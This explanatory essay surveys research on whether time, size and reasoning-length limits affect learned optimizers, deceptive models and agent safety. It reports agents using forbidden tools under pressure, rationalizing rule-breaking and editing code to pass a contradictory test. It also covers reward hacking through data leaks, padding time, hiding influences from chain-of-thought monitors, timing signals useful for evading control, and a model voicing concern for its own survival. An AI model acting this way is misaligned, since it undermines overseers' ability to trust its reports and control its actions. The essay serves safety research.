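Even a gently trained model may search hard for a high-scoring plan each time it runs. Developers can limit that search by capping the model's running time, its size or the amount of reasoning it writes. Some researchers have hoped that these caps would also stop training from producing models with goals of their own.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes systems that optimize from products of optimization. A bottle cap holds water in because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does not search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is a search of this kind over a model's possible settings. A learned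 optimizer is a trained model that also searches, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a model may learn to seek red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

### Why a time limit should disfavor learned optimizers

The argument assumes that any given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

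The next premise is that training and the running model can share the work of finding good actions. Training can build in rules of thumb that suit many cases, or it can build in a search procedure that the model uses to find a good action in each case. Search takes time because the model has to compare options whenever it runs, while a built-in rule gives an answer almost at once. If training penalizes running time, it should therefore do more of the work itself.

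Limiting a model's computation improves safety only if fixed rules are also less dangerous than search. A model without an internal objective can still fail in unfamiliar situations, but it is less likely to competently pursue the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the division of labor with a simple formula. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, and building a model that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of them. Training must divide the rest among all N situations, but the model can apply its whole search to whichever one it faces. Each situation therefore receives

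(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training chooses the x that maximizes this total. The more varied the environment, the more attractive search becomes.

We can add a time penalty by subtracting c for each bit of search. If P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x for N kinds of situation is N(1 − c)/2, up to a maximum of 10, where building the search uses all 100 bits. With ten kinds of situation, the model does 5 bits of search without a penalty and 2.5 with a penalty of 0.5. With forty or more, it does the full 10 bits with or without that penalty. A penalty above 1 eliminates search, but with a hundred kinds of situation, each then receives 1 bit of optimization instead of 10. In this example, a time penalty either has the least effect or sacrifices the most optimization in varied environments, where a general-purpose agent would be most useful.

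Designers may not want to give up search. Hubinger and colleagues point out, for example, that the best chess programs of the time combined learned rules of thumb with a search procedure that programmers had written by hand. They suggest that supplying such a procedure could reduce the pressure on a model to learn one, and would let designers specify or train the procedure's objective directly.

### Small programs can be slow

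A limit on size has the opposite effect. Suppose a short formula turns each 20-digit binary key into a different 20-digit binary code, and a program must find the key for any given code. A table that lists the key for each of the 1,048,576 codes needs only one step, but it takes up about 2.6 megabytes. A program that tries one key after another until the formula produces the right code is only a few lines long, but it can take up to 1,048,576 steps.

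A cap of 1,000 steps rules out the simple search and a cap of one megabyte rules out the full table, but a program can satisfy both caps by combining the two methods. If it starts from a code and applies the formula repeatedly, it eventually returns to that code, and the number just before that is the key. By storing about 1,050 shortcuts along these loops, it can find any key in about 1,000 steps with a few kilobytes of memory.

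Training usually favors compact models, partly because networks have limited capacity and partly because they tend to fit simple patterns first. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that must find its way through one long maze. A list of every turn takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training that favors short programs might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. They therefore hypothesize that penalizing a model's size favors learned optimizers, while penalizing its running time disfavors them.

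However, they call the time penalty "a double-edged sword", because it could worsen the goals of any learned optimizers that still arise. For example, a child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances twenty years later, which takes much longer than caring about pain directly. In the same way, a time penalty favors models that pursue a ready-made proxy, because they don't have to work out what serves the real objective. A size limit does not solve this problem, since some unintended objectives are probably simpler than the intended one.

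Hubinger and colleagues offered these claims as hypotheses and did not test them. They noted that "optimizer" had no precise general definition, and that researchers could not inspect networks well enough to tell whether a given model was one.

### Could the most efficient program have its own goal?

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks more narrowly whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", which does its task well only because that serves some other goal. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so its size limits its total computation, whereas a short program can run the same loop a million times. In the example with the key, both the full table and the simple search would need huge circuits, because a circuit would need a separate copy of the formula for every key it tried.

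Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit that solves a task cannot be a daemon. A daemon has to use some of its gates to work out whether it should do the task well. If we replaced those gates with the answer "yes", the circuit would be smaller and could never decide otherwise.

Christiano also describes obstacles to proving this. The idea of a daemon is still vague, and a daemon's reasoning could be as hard to disentangle as an encrypted message. A smaller circuit might exist even though no efficient method could construct it from the original, which would rule out the most obvious kind of proof. He thinks the answer has little direct importance, because realistic training methods strongly favor simplicity as well as efficiency.

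In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit that solves a task could behave deceptively. Suppose the most efficient way to solve a family of tasks, such as classifying images from a new set of labeled examples, is to train a model on the examples and then run it. Suppose also that for one of these tasks, this procedure finds a model that behaves well only until it detects that training is over. The smallest circuit that solves every task in the family must then contain the training procedure, so it will produce the deceptive model on one input. The size limit applies to the circuit as a whole, and an efficient training procedure need not find an efficient model.

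One commenter objected that the smallest circuit could simply contain the policies that training would find. Hubinger replied that a list of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a training procedure stays the same size. The reply is plausible for a large enough family of tasks, but it does not show that training would be more efficient than a good set of direct rules. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or search. It assumes, without proving, that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can misbehave on one of them, and shows only that some single task then has the same problem.

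Even if the fastest programs were safe, they might not be good enough to use. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's later view that deceptive models are slower than aligned ones, but that strongly favoring models that compute little would produce uncompetitive models.

Ordinary training does not search for the fastest program. A standard network does the same amount of computation on each input whatever its parameters are, so adjusting them cannot make it faster. Training can reduce running time only if the parameters can affect how long the model computes.

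### Agents that pay for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a game-playing program choose how often to run its network. They started with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward from each available action. It normally chooses an action every five frames, or 12 times a second. Their version, Compute DQN, also chooses whether to hold each action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It receives a fixed penalty for each decision, because deciding requires running the network, while holding an action requires almost no computation.

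In each game, the researchers set the penalty per decision equal to the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN. An ordinary DQN's net reward would then be zero, so Compute DQN had to score more points or make fewer decisions to earn a positive net reward.

Across 46 Atari games, Compute DQN made an average of 3.6 decisions per second, less than a third of the usual number, and scored higher than DQN in 75 percent of the games. Its largest gain was 487 percent and its largest loss was 30 percent. The penalty for making decisions may not have caused the higher scores. Both programs trained for 40 million decisions, so Compute DQN played for much longer because it decided less often. Holding actions may also have helped it explore, although a DQN with a similarly low fixed decision rate did not match it.

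Compute DQN learned to decide more often when timing mattered. In Pong, this was usually just before the ball reached its paddle. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out a wall of blocks, it decided more often as the ball sped up and less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall.

In Breakout, Compute DQN's decision rate halved during the first million decisions, before it could play well enough to make frequent decisions worthwhile. The rate rose again as its play improved. It may have avoided the lasting collapse into caution that Zhang and colleagues feared for their router because Breakout rewards every block the ball hits, not only the final result.

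In shorter training runs, Orenstein and colleagues also multiplied the penalty on computation by up to ten. Scores in Pong hardly changed, but in Breakout and Asterix the agent gave up points to save computation. Deciding less often can also make an agent slower to react. While it holds an action for 40 frames, it can't respond for two-thirds of a second, which could be dangerous for a robot working near people.

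Penalizing computation changed how often the network ran in the experiment. The researchers did not examine whether the network searched internally, so the experiment did not test whether such a penalty prevents learned optimizers from forming.

### The price of a token

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which lets them store intermediate results and control how long they compute. Hubinger and colleagues expected such storage to favor learned optimizers, since it gives a model more time to finish its computation. Developers often penalize long reasoning during training, mainly to reduce costs.

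Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for the number of tokens stated in its instructions. If the target is T and the model uses n tokens, its reward is

correct − α|T − n|,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α to 0.0003. Once the model has reached the target, another 1,000 tokens cost 0.3, so they must raise the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points to pay for themselves. Below the target, another 1,000 tokens earn 0.3 even if they are useless, which gives the model a reason to pad its reasoning.

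If the target were zero, the penalty would apply to every token of thinking. The table shows the expected reward for three made-up questions that the model can answer either immediately or after thinking for 1,000 tokens.

| Question | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy after 1,000 tokens | Reward without thinking | Reward after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
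| Medium | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0% | 20% | 0 | −0.10 |

The model should think only about the medium question. Skipping the reasoning on the easy question saves 1,000 tokens and loses little accuracy. The model should also give up immediately on the hard question, even though thinking would sometimes produce the right answer. When no amount of thinking improves accuracy enough to justify the tokens it uses, the best reasoning length is zero, which is a corner solution.

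A small change in difficulty can also cause a large change in the best length. If a problem needs 2,000 tokens to reach 70 percent accuracy and using fewer gives no benefit, the net reward for thinking is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, where 0.6 is the length penalty. If the problem needs 2,500 tokens, the net reward is −0.05, so the best length drops from 2,000 tokens to zero.

Aggarwal and Welleck used targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. Their second version, which treats the target as a maximum, avoids the incentive to give up because a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. A right answer earns 0.5 + α(T − n), limited to between 0 and 1. On the hard question, the model would earn nothing by giving up, but would earn 0.1 on average by thinking for 1,000 tokens with a target of 1,000.

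Length control had little effect on accuracy. On mathematics problems, the model trained to match a target length missed it by about 3 percent on average and scored about 1 point below a comparable model without length control. The version trained with a maximum length scored the same as the comparable model. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cut off the reasoning or forced it to continue. A model trained to work within a limit can therefore do much better than one whose limit is imposed only when it runs.

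The South Korean company Naver also used the technique, training its model with both kinds of reward at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Models are often most accurate at an intermediate reasoning length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several ways of controlling length and reports this pattern in both mathematics and programming. The accuracy of each model's most common answer kept improving with length, even when the model's average accuracy leveled off or fell. Longer reasoning thus seems to have made individual answers more varied without making the most common answer worse.

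A model can also stay accurate on its training task while taking shortcuts elsewhere. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes 2026 experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague on small models, including Qwen3-4B. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, and its accuracy on competition problems held up.

The researchers then asked both models to count the spelling errors in a long text that contained one. The original model answered correctly 94 percent of the time, mostly by checking every word, and the new model 84 percent. In half of its failures, the new model had judged whole paragraphs at once. It went back to checking every word when the researchers asked it to work step by step. The drop in accuracy is uncertain because each figure comes from only 100 attempts.

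In another test, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the full result. After the strongest length training, it often stopped copying the code at the point where the function had been, with no sign of this in its reasoning. But when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, its performance recovered fully. The model had mainly been skipping text that it only needed to copy.

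Both shortcuts resemble what happens to attributes that an objective omits. Training rewarded short, correct answers to mathematics problems, but the reward did not depend on careful proofreading or complete code. The penalty also changed how the models refused requests. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the trained models gave curt refusals more often and explained ones less often, but complied about as often as before.

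### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Developers also read a model's reasoning to check for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. But Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that some kinds of training may make reasoning less revealing. In one test, they add something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then measure how well a monitor can detect this influence from the reasoning alone.

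*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this test on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It compared three ways to shorten reasoning: cutting off long responses during training, giving the model a target length as Aggarwal and Welleck did, and rewarding responses that were shorter than others to the same question.

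The monitor could usually still detect the influence. When a prompt revealed the user's opinions, the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08, although the reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. Other prompts added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. With a target of 512 tokens, the score on these questions fell by more than 0.2 for all three models.

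The models' reasoning obscured this influence in different ways. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share in which Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the misleading sentence rose from 6 to 40 percent. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the sentence only as support for a conclusion seemingly reached on medical grounds. How much shorter the reasoning had become than the original model's mattered most, rather than its length in tokens.

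Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which they define as how much a model's reasoning on one question helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. For example, one model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost no one else. After length training, it still described moderately raised glucose as the main risk factor but predicted diabetes for such patients only about half the time, so an observer could not have predicted those answers from any explanation, however long.

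No method was reliably best. Cutting off long responses shortened the reasoning of two models by 42 and 29 percent without reducing faithfulness, perhaps because it put no pressure on responses that were already short. But rewarding relative brevity shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and slightly improved its faithfulness.

Other studies disagree about whether shorter reasoning makes models less transparent. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* describes a July 2026 paper in which models kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but revealed much less about what drove their answers. Feron and his colleague found instead that when a hint changed a model's answer, the models with the shortest reasoning were the most likely to give the hint as their reason. In the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B, a shift toward shorter responses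 could account for only about 41 percent of the increase in how often the model acknowledged the hint.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of faithfulness. An earlier paper reported that length penalties reduced faithfulness, which it measured by searching the reasoning for keywords from the hint. It therefore also counted responses that mentioned the hint but claimed to ignore it. Feron and his colleague counted only responses that used the hint as a reason, and on the same models this measure rose.

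A model can also satisfy a length penalty without reasoning less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese, probably because Chinese has no spaces between words and a simple counter registers very few of them.

Rewarding longer reasoning does not reliably help a monitor either. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), models rewarded for length sometimes filled their reasoning with repetitive text. On one set of programming tasks, a monitor caught about a tenth as many cases after this training as after training aimed directly at monitorability, although the average reasoning length was the same. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer responses during training made a small model's reasoning less monitorable in most subjects. Long reasoning can also be hard to follow, and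 *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that it hampers weaker models that oversee stronger ones. Moderate pressure toward brevity may therefore help a monitor, even though severe compression can remove information the monitor needs.

### When longer reasoning makes behavior worse

Longer reasoning can also lead to worse answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to find cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, such as questions with irrelevant details. Standard arithmetic tests showed no such decline. In separate safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer. This was a change in what the model wrote about itself, so it does not show that it would act to protect itself.

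Better training can remove some of these losses. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model that answered questions about sound did much worse when it reasoned for longer. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning reversed this and brought peak accuracy to 76.5 percent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak only to 77.1 percent, but the model needed 35 to 40 tokens to reach it.

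Sometimes the harm comes from how a system uses the extra computation. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to four times their usual token allowance on programming problems. Each model wrote three solutions and chose one. Accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt, largely because the models often failed to return a usable choice. When the researchers kept the first available solution in those cases, accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with a single attempt, with no change in the amount of computation.

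That remedy works only when a program can discard a failed attempt. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress after every two steps on tasks that required operating apps, again with up to four times the usual allowance. Its success rate fell from 49 to 34 percent, and it could not undo actions it had already taken.

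## Language-model agents under deadlines and scarce resources

Language-model agents at work also face deadlines, shrinking budgets and tools that stop working. Several studies report that such pressure makes them break safety rules more often. But most of these studies also block every permitted way to finish the task, so they are better evidence of how agents respond to an impossible demand than of how they respond to a tight budget.

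### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models from 2024 and 2025 into simulated workplaces. It ran each of its 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tasks in all. The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (attempts by an AI system to copy itself or extend its control).

Each task gives the agent a safe tool and a dangerous one that, according to the instructions, achieve the same result. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error comes from the tool's software, not from its own request. After up to 12 turns, the agent receives a message that adds pressure. A run can include up to 12 such messages, each more severe than the last, and ends early only if the agent uses the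 dangerous tool.

The models used the dangerous tool in 18.6 percent of tasks on average before any pressure message, and in 46.9 percent by the end of the twelve messages. The models differed widely. The rate rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3, and from 3.7 to 77.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Deadlines and shortages had about the same effect as the other kinds of pressure. The table gives the share of tasks in which the models used the dangerous tool, with separate columns for the two models that used it least.

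| Kind of pressure | Average of 12 models | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% | 11.9% | 17.3% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| Deadlines | 46.4% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| Threats to the agent | 45.3% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Offers of power | 42.8% | 10.4% | 7.2% |

Deadlines and scarce resources had the largest effects on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, though the differences for o3 are small. The categories also mix different kinds of pressure. The deadline messages combine less time with greater damage from delay, more urgent wording, closer monitoring and, oddly, a larger allocation of resources. The shortages existed only in the text, because the agent had the same number of turns under every kind of pressure.

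Pressure may not account for the whole rise of 28 points. The final figure counts any use of the dangerous tool at any stage, and an agent has up to 156 turns in which to use it, compared with 12 before the first pressure message. The experiment has no comparison group that received twelve neutral requests to continue. On average across models, 35 percent of the misuse came before any pressure message, and another 23 percent came after the first and mildest one. At the lowest intensity, a deadline is more than six months away and the agent still has at least 95 percent of its computing capacity. Repeated requests may therefore have mattered more than scarcity.

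Because the safe tool never works, the only permitted outcome is an unfinished task. An agent can declare that it is giving up, as GPT-4o did at 52 percent of the pressure levels, but it still receives the next message. The result shows how long agents keep refusing an impossible task when someone keeps insisting.

The models' choices also depended on superficial cues. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the dangerous tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time. Yet giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised its average use from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

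### When the rules block the goal

Jiang and Tang, whose agent booked a forbidden flight to Tokyo, adapted three existing sets of tasks (planning trips, using websites and calling software tools) and added a medical scenario. They imposed strict rules and gave the agents goals that conflicted with those rules. In some cases no plan could satisfy both the rules and the goal.

The table shows how five models behaved under low and high pressure. The last column is GPT-4o's score, from 0 to 5, for how far a model's reasoning acknowledged a rule and then argued for breaking it.

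| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Goals reached, low to high pressure | Rationalization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% to 32% | 13% to 9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% to 33% | 12% to 12% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% to 40% | 48% to 50% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% to 47% | 66% to 59% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% to 55% | 61% to 69% | 4.6 |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but only Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o reached more goals. Breaking rules therefore did not generally pay.

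Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in compliance, because more capable models construct better excuses. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from five models and GPT-4o judged its own excuses. The two strongest models also started with the highest compliance, so they had further to fall. Relative to its starting level, GPT-4o's compliance fell by 23 percent, while that of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, fell by 24 percent. Even under high pressure, GPT-4o followed more of the rules than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure.

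Asking a model to criticize its plan before acting increased the drop in compliance by 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and reduced it by 0.8 points for Qwen3-32B. Greater ability may affect how a model explains its violations more than how often it commits them.

The researchers also tested a remedy called pressure isolation, in which the planning part of the system no longer receives urgent wording or the stream of failed attempts. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance from 47 to 56 percent, but it added less than 3 points for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4o, 88 percent of the decline in compliance remained, which suggests that the urgent signals did not cause all of it. Some of the remaining decline may come from the conflict between the goal and the rules, which isolation leaves in place, or the isolation may have been incomplete.

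A preliminary travel-planning study tested conditions closer to ordinary work. It either extended the task beyond fifty steps or made the tools return occasional errors, without adding urgent messages. Both changes lowered compliance, especially with requirements the user had stated explicitly. Difficulty alone can therefore lead to violations, perhaps because an agent loses track of its instructions over a long task.

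### Shortcuts in words and in deeds

Models look much better behaved when researchers only ask them what they would do. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, held 2,310 conversations with seven recent models. In 1,400 of these, a model faced a workplace dilemma and chose between an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Some dilemmas involved no pressure, while others involved a deadline, an impossible task, repeated criticism or a threat of shutdown.

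When the models answered as themselves, they took the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to take on human impulses such as stress and fear, they took it in 64 of 700, and each step up the pressure scale raised the odds by 40 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus made nearly all of these choices, so the trend mainly reflects how those two models behave when playing a role.

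An earlier pilot had produced only 2 shortcuts in 136 answers. These were too few to compare levels of pressure well, so the pilot is weak evidence that pressure is harmless. Ozer and Nti therefore replaced the available shortcuts with less clearly wrong ones before the main experiment.

They then gave five of the models 20 small coding tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function had to ignore punctuation when it checked whether a phrase reads the same backward, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agent to follow the specification, that passing all the tests was the condition for acceptance, and not to change the test file, so no solution could satisfy all three demands.

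GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of its coding runs by changing its program to satisfy the faulty test. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 runs. Asking a model about shortcuts is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does during a task.

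Added pressure had a smaller effect than the contradiction itself. The three models that cheated did so in 68 percent of runs with no added pressure, 86 percent after a history of failure and criticism, and 67 percent under a threat of shutdown. The two kinds of pressure combined had no statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. None of the coding tasks had a deadline.

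Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the cheating. Under the new instruction, the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and the agent could leave the test failing and explain why. None of seven models then cheated in 280 runs, whether or not the prompt mentioned repeated failure. No solution could meet all the original requirements, and the original instructions had not indicated which one to drop. The added sentence specified which one and gave the agent a permitted way to finish.

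### Shortcuts when honest work is possible

Agents can also misbehave when a task is possible. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict values from tables of data and to raise their score on a public test. In two of the three kinds of task, the data contained a real pattern that a model could learn, but also a leak. For instance, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the test, so an agent could look up part of the answer. The third kind contained only random data, so the honest result was to report that nothing could be learned.

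AI judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking, defined here as raising the public score in a way that fails on new data. The rate was 82.5 and 72.5 percent on the two tasks with a leak and 16.3 percent on the random data. Each agent had a time budget, but the experiment varied the data and the instructions, not the budget. The results therefore show that agents take optional shortcuts, but not whether a shorter deadline would make them do so more often.

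A rule warning against leaks and similar shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60 to 54 percent, a much weaker effect than the sentence about priorities had in the coding tasks. This may be because that sentence gave the agents an acceptable way to miss their target, while the warning left them still trying to raise their public score. However, the models and tasks also differed.

### What a time limit changes in ordinary work

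The cleanest evidence on time limits concerns performance. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Six models also attempted every task at shorter limits, from 1/2 to 1/128 of the full time. For each model and task, only the limit and its mention in the instructions changed.

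The table shows average scores, where 0 matches the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result. A model can use slightly more than 100 percent of its time because the program enforces the limit only between turns.

| Model | Score at 1/128 of the limit | Score at 1/16 | Score at 1/4 | Score at the full limit | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
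| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 74–103% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 56–94% |

The two Claude models used a fairly steady share of each time limit, even though the longest was 128 times the shortest. The two GPT models worked almost to the end of every limit. The GPT models did better when time was short, while Claude Fable 5.2 did best at the full limit.

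For the GPT models, each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points. Going from four hours to eight would then add about as much as going from one hour to two, so each extra hour adds less as the limit grows.

Time limits also affected performance when no run reached them. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 either four or eight hours on two tasks. With the eight-hour limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, even though most of those runs finished within four hours. Raising a limit that was never reached would not have changed a perfect optimizer's performance.

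Opus seems to have planned its pace around the time limit it read in the instructions. On the aircraft task, the scarce resource was twelve test flights. Opus used all twelve in every run and usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours to spare. It took its twelfth flight after a median of 79 minutes when it had eight hours and 51 minutes when it had four. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

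A stated limit can therefore act as an instruction about how thoroughly to work. A developer who halves an agent's time to reduce risk may get less careful work, even if the agent needed only half the time.

Whether shorter limits also lead to more cheating is unknown, because Cole and colleagues report no rate of attempted cheating at those limits. In the main runs at the full limit, they found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent. Attempts to tamper with the scoring program never raised a score.

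### Can agents work for a set time?

A time limit sets when an agent must stop, while a requested duration also means it should keep working until then. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from existing benchmarks and asked them to work on each for the full requested time, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

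| Agent | Runs within 5 percent of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |

Claude Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It exceeded the shortest time requested for each task in 79 percent of cases and stopped before the longest in 89 percent. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when each ran in the software normally used for the other, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

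This seems to conflict with the steady share of time that Claude Fable 5.2 used in the engineering tasks. The kind of work may partly explain the difference. When asked to work 16 times as long, Fable 5.1 worked about 8 times as long on open-ended tasks, where an agent can always improve its result, but only about 1.6 times as long on the other tasks, which often have a definite end. The engineering tasks were all open-ended, but the two studies also used different versions of Fable and different instructions.

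An agent can keep track of time well without using it for useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. This resembles the padding that a target reasoning length encourages.

The overruns matter more for safety because they are another sign that agents may exceed limits that exist only in their instructions. Better timekeeping would help agents stay within time limits, but it could also help them avoid control. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

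### Is using the whole budget a safety problem?

An agent may work until its time runs out simply because it finds that more work still helps. At the full time limit, GPT-6.1 Sol used 95 percent of its time and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75 percent, and their scores were almost equal. These figures are not evidence that Sol was more dangerous.

An agent can be unsafe even when much of its budget is unspent. In the tests with the failing safe tool, nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's misuse came before the first pressure message, when it had used few of its possible turns. An agent can also finish early because it skipped a safety check. Developers therefore can't tell much about safety from the share of a budget that an agent uses unless they also know what it did with that share and what it gave up.

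Using all of a resource becomes a problem when the objective leaves out its cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the same share of their time, but an average attempt cost $235 with Astra and $52 with Sol. Their scores, which don't account for this cost, differed by 3 points.

Extra work can also spoil a good result. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. An agent may also gamble near the end of its budget if it can lose only what it has left, so developers should monitor that stage closely.

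Shorter runs would give an agent less time to cause trouble, but they can also reduce its performance. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, chosen using the tests available to the agent. Across five tasks and two models, the full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. A developer would need some evidence that shorter runs were safer before accepting that loss, and these experiments do not provide it.

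### How to isolate the effect of a budget

A controlled test would vary only the limit, keep the task, tools and wording the same, and leave a safe route available. Suppose an agent must update a customer database. The safe route takes six tool calls, including a backup and a check, and a forbidden shortcut takes three. The table shows what two explanations of rule-breaking predict as the cap on calls is lowered.

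| Cap on tool calls | Is the safe route possible? | Violations if only impossibility matters | Violations if scarcity also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes, with plenty to spare | Normal rate | Normal rate |
| 8 | Yes, with two to spare | Normal rate | Somewhat higher |
| 6 | Yes, with none to spare | Normal rate | Higher still |
| 5 | No | Higher | Higher |

The experiments with blocked routes resemble the last row. The evidence that would settle the question lies in the middle two.

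A real agent makes mistakes, so it may need more than the six calls that would be enough for a perfect agent. Researchers should therefore run the same task without the shortcut and record how often each model finishes at each cap on calls. If a model finishes in 90 percent of runs with eight calls but in only 20 percent with six, six calls are usually too few for that model.

Experiments should also vary the stated limit separately from the enforced one. Some agents could be told they have 8 calls and others that they have 20, while the program allows each agent 20. Comparing the two groups over their first 8 calls would show the effect of the stated number. The program should enforce the limit where the agent cannot alter it, since a deadline that the agent can extend does not really constrain it.

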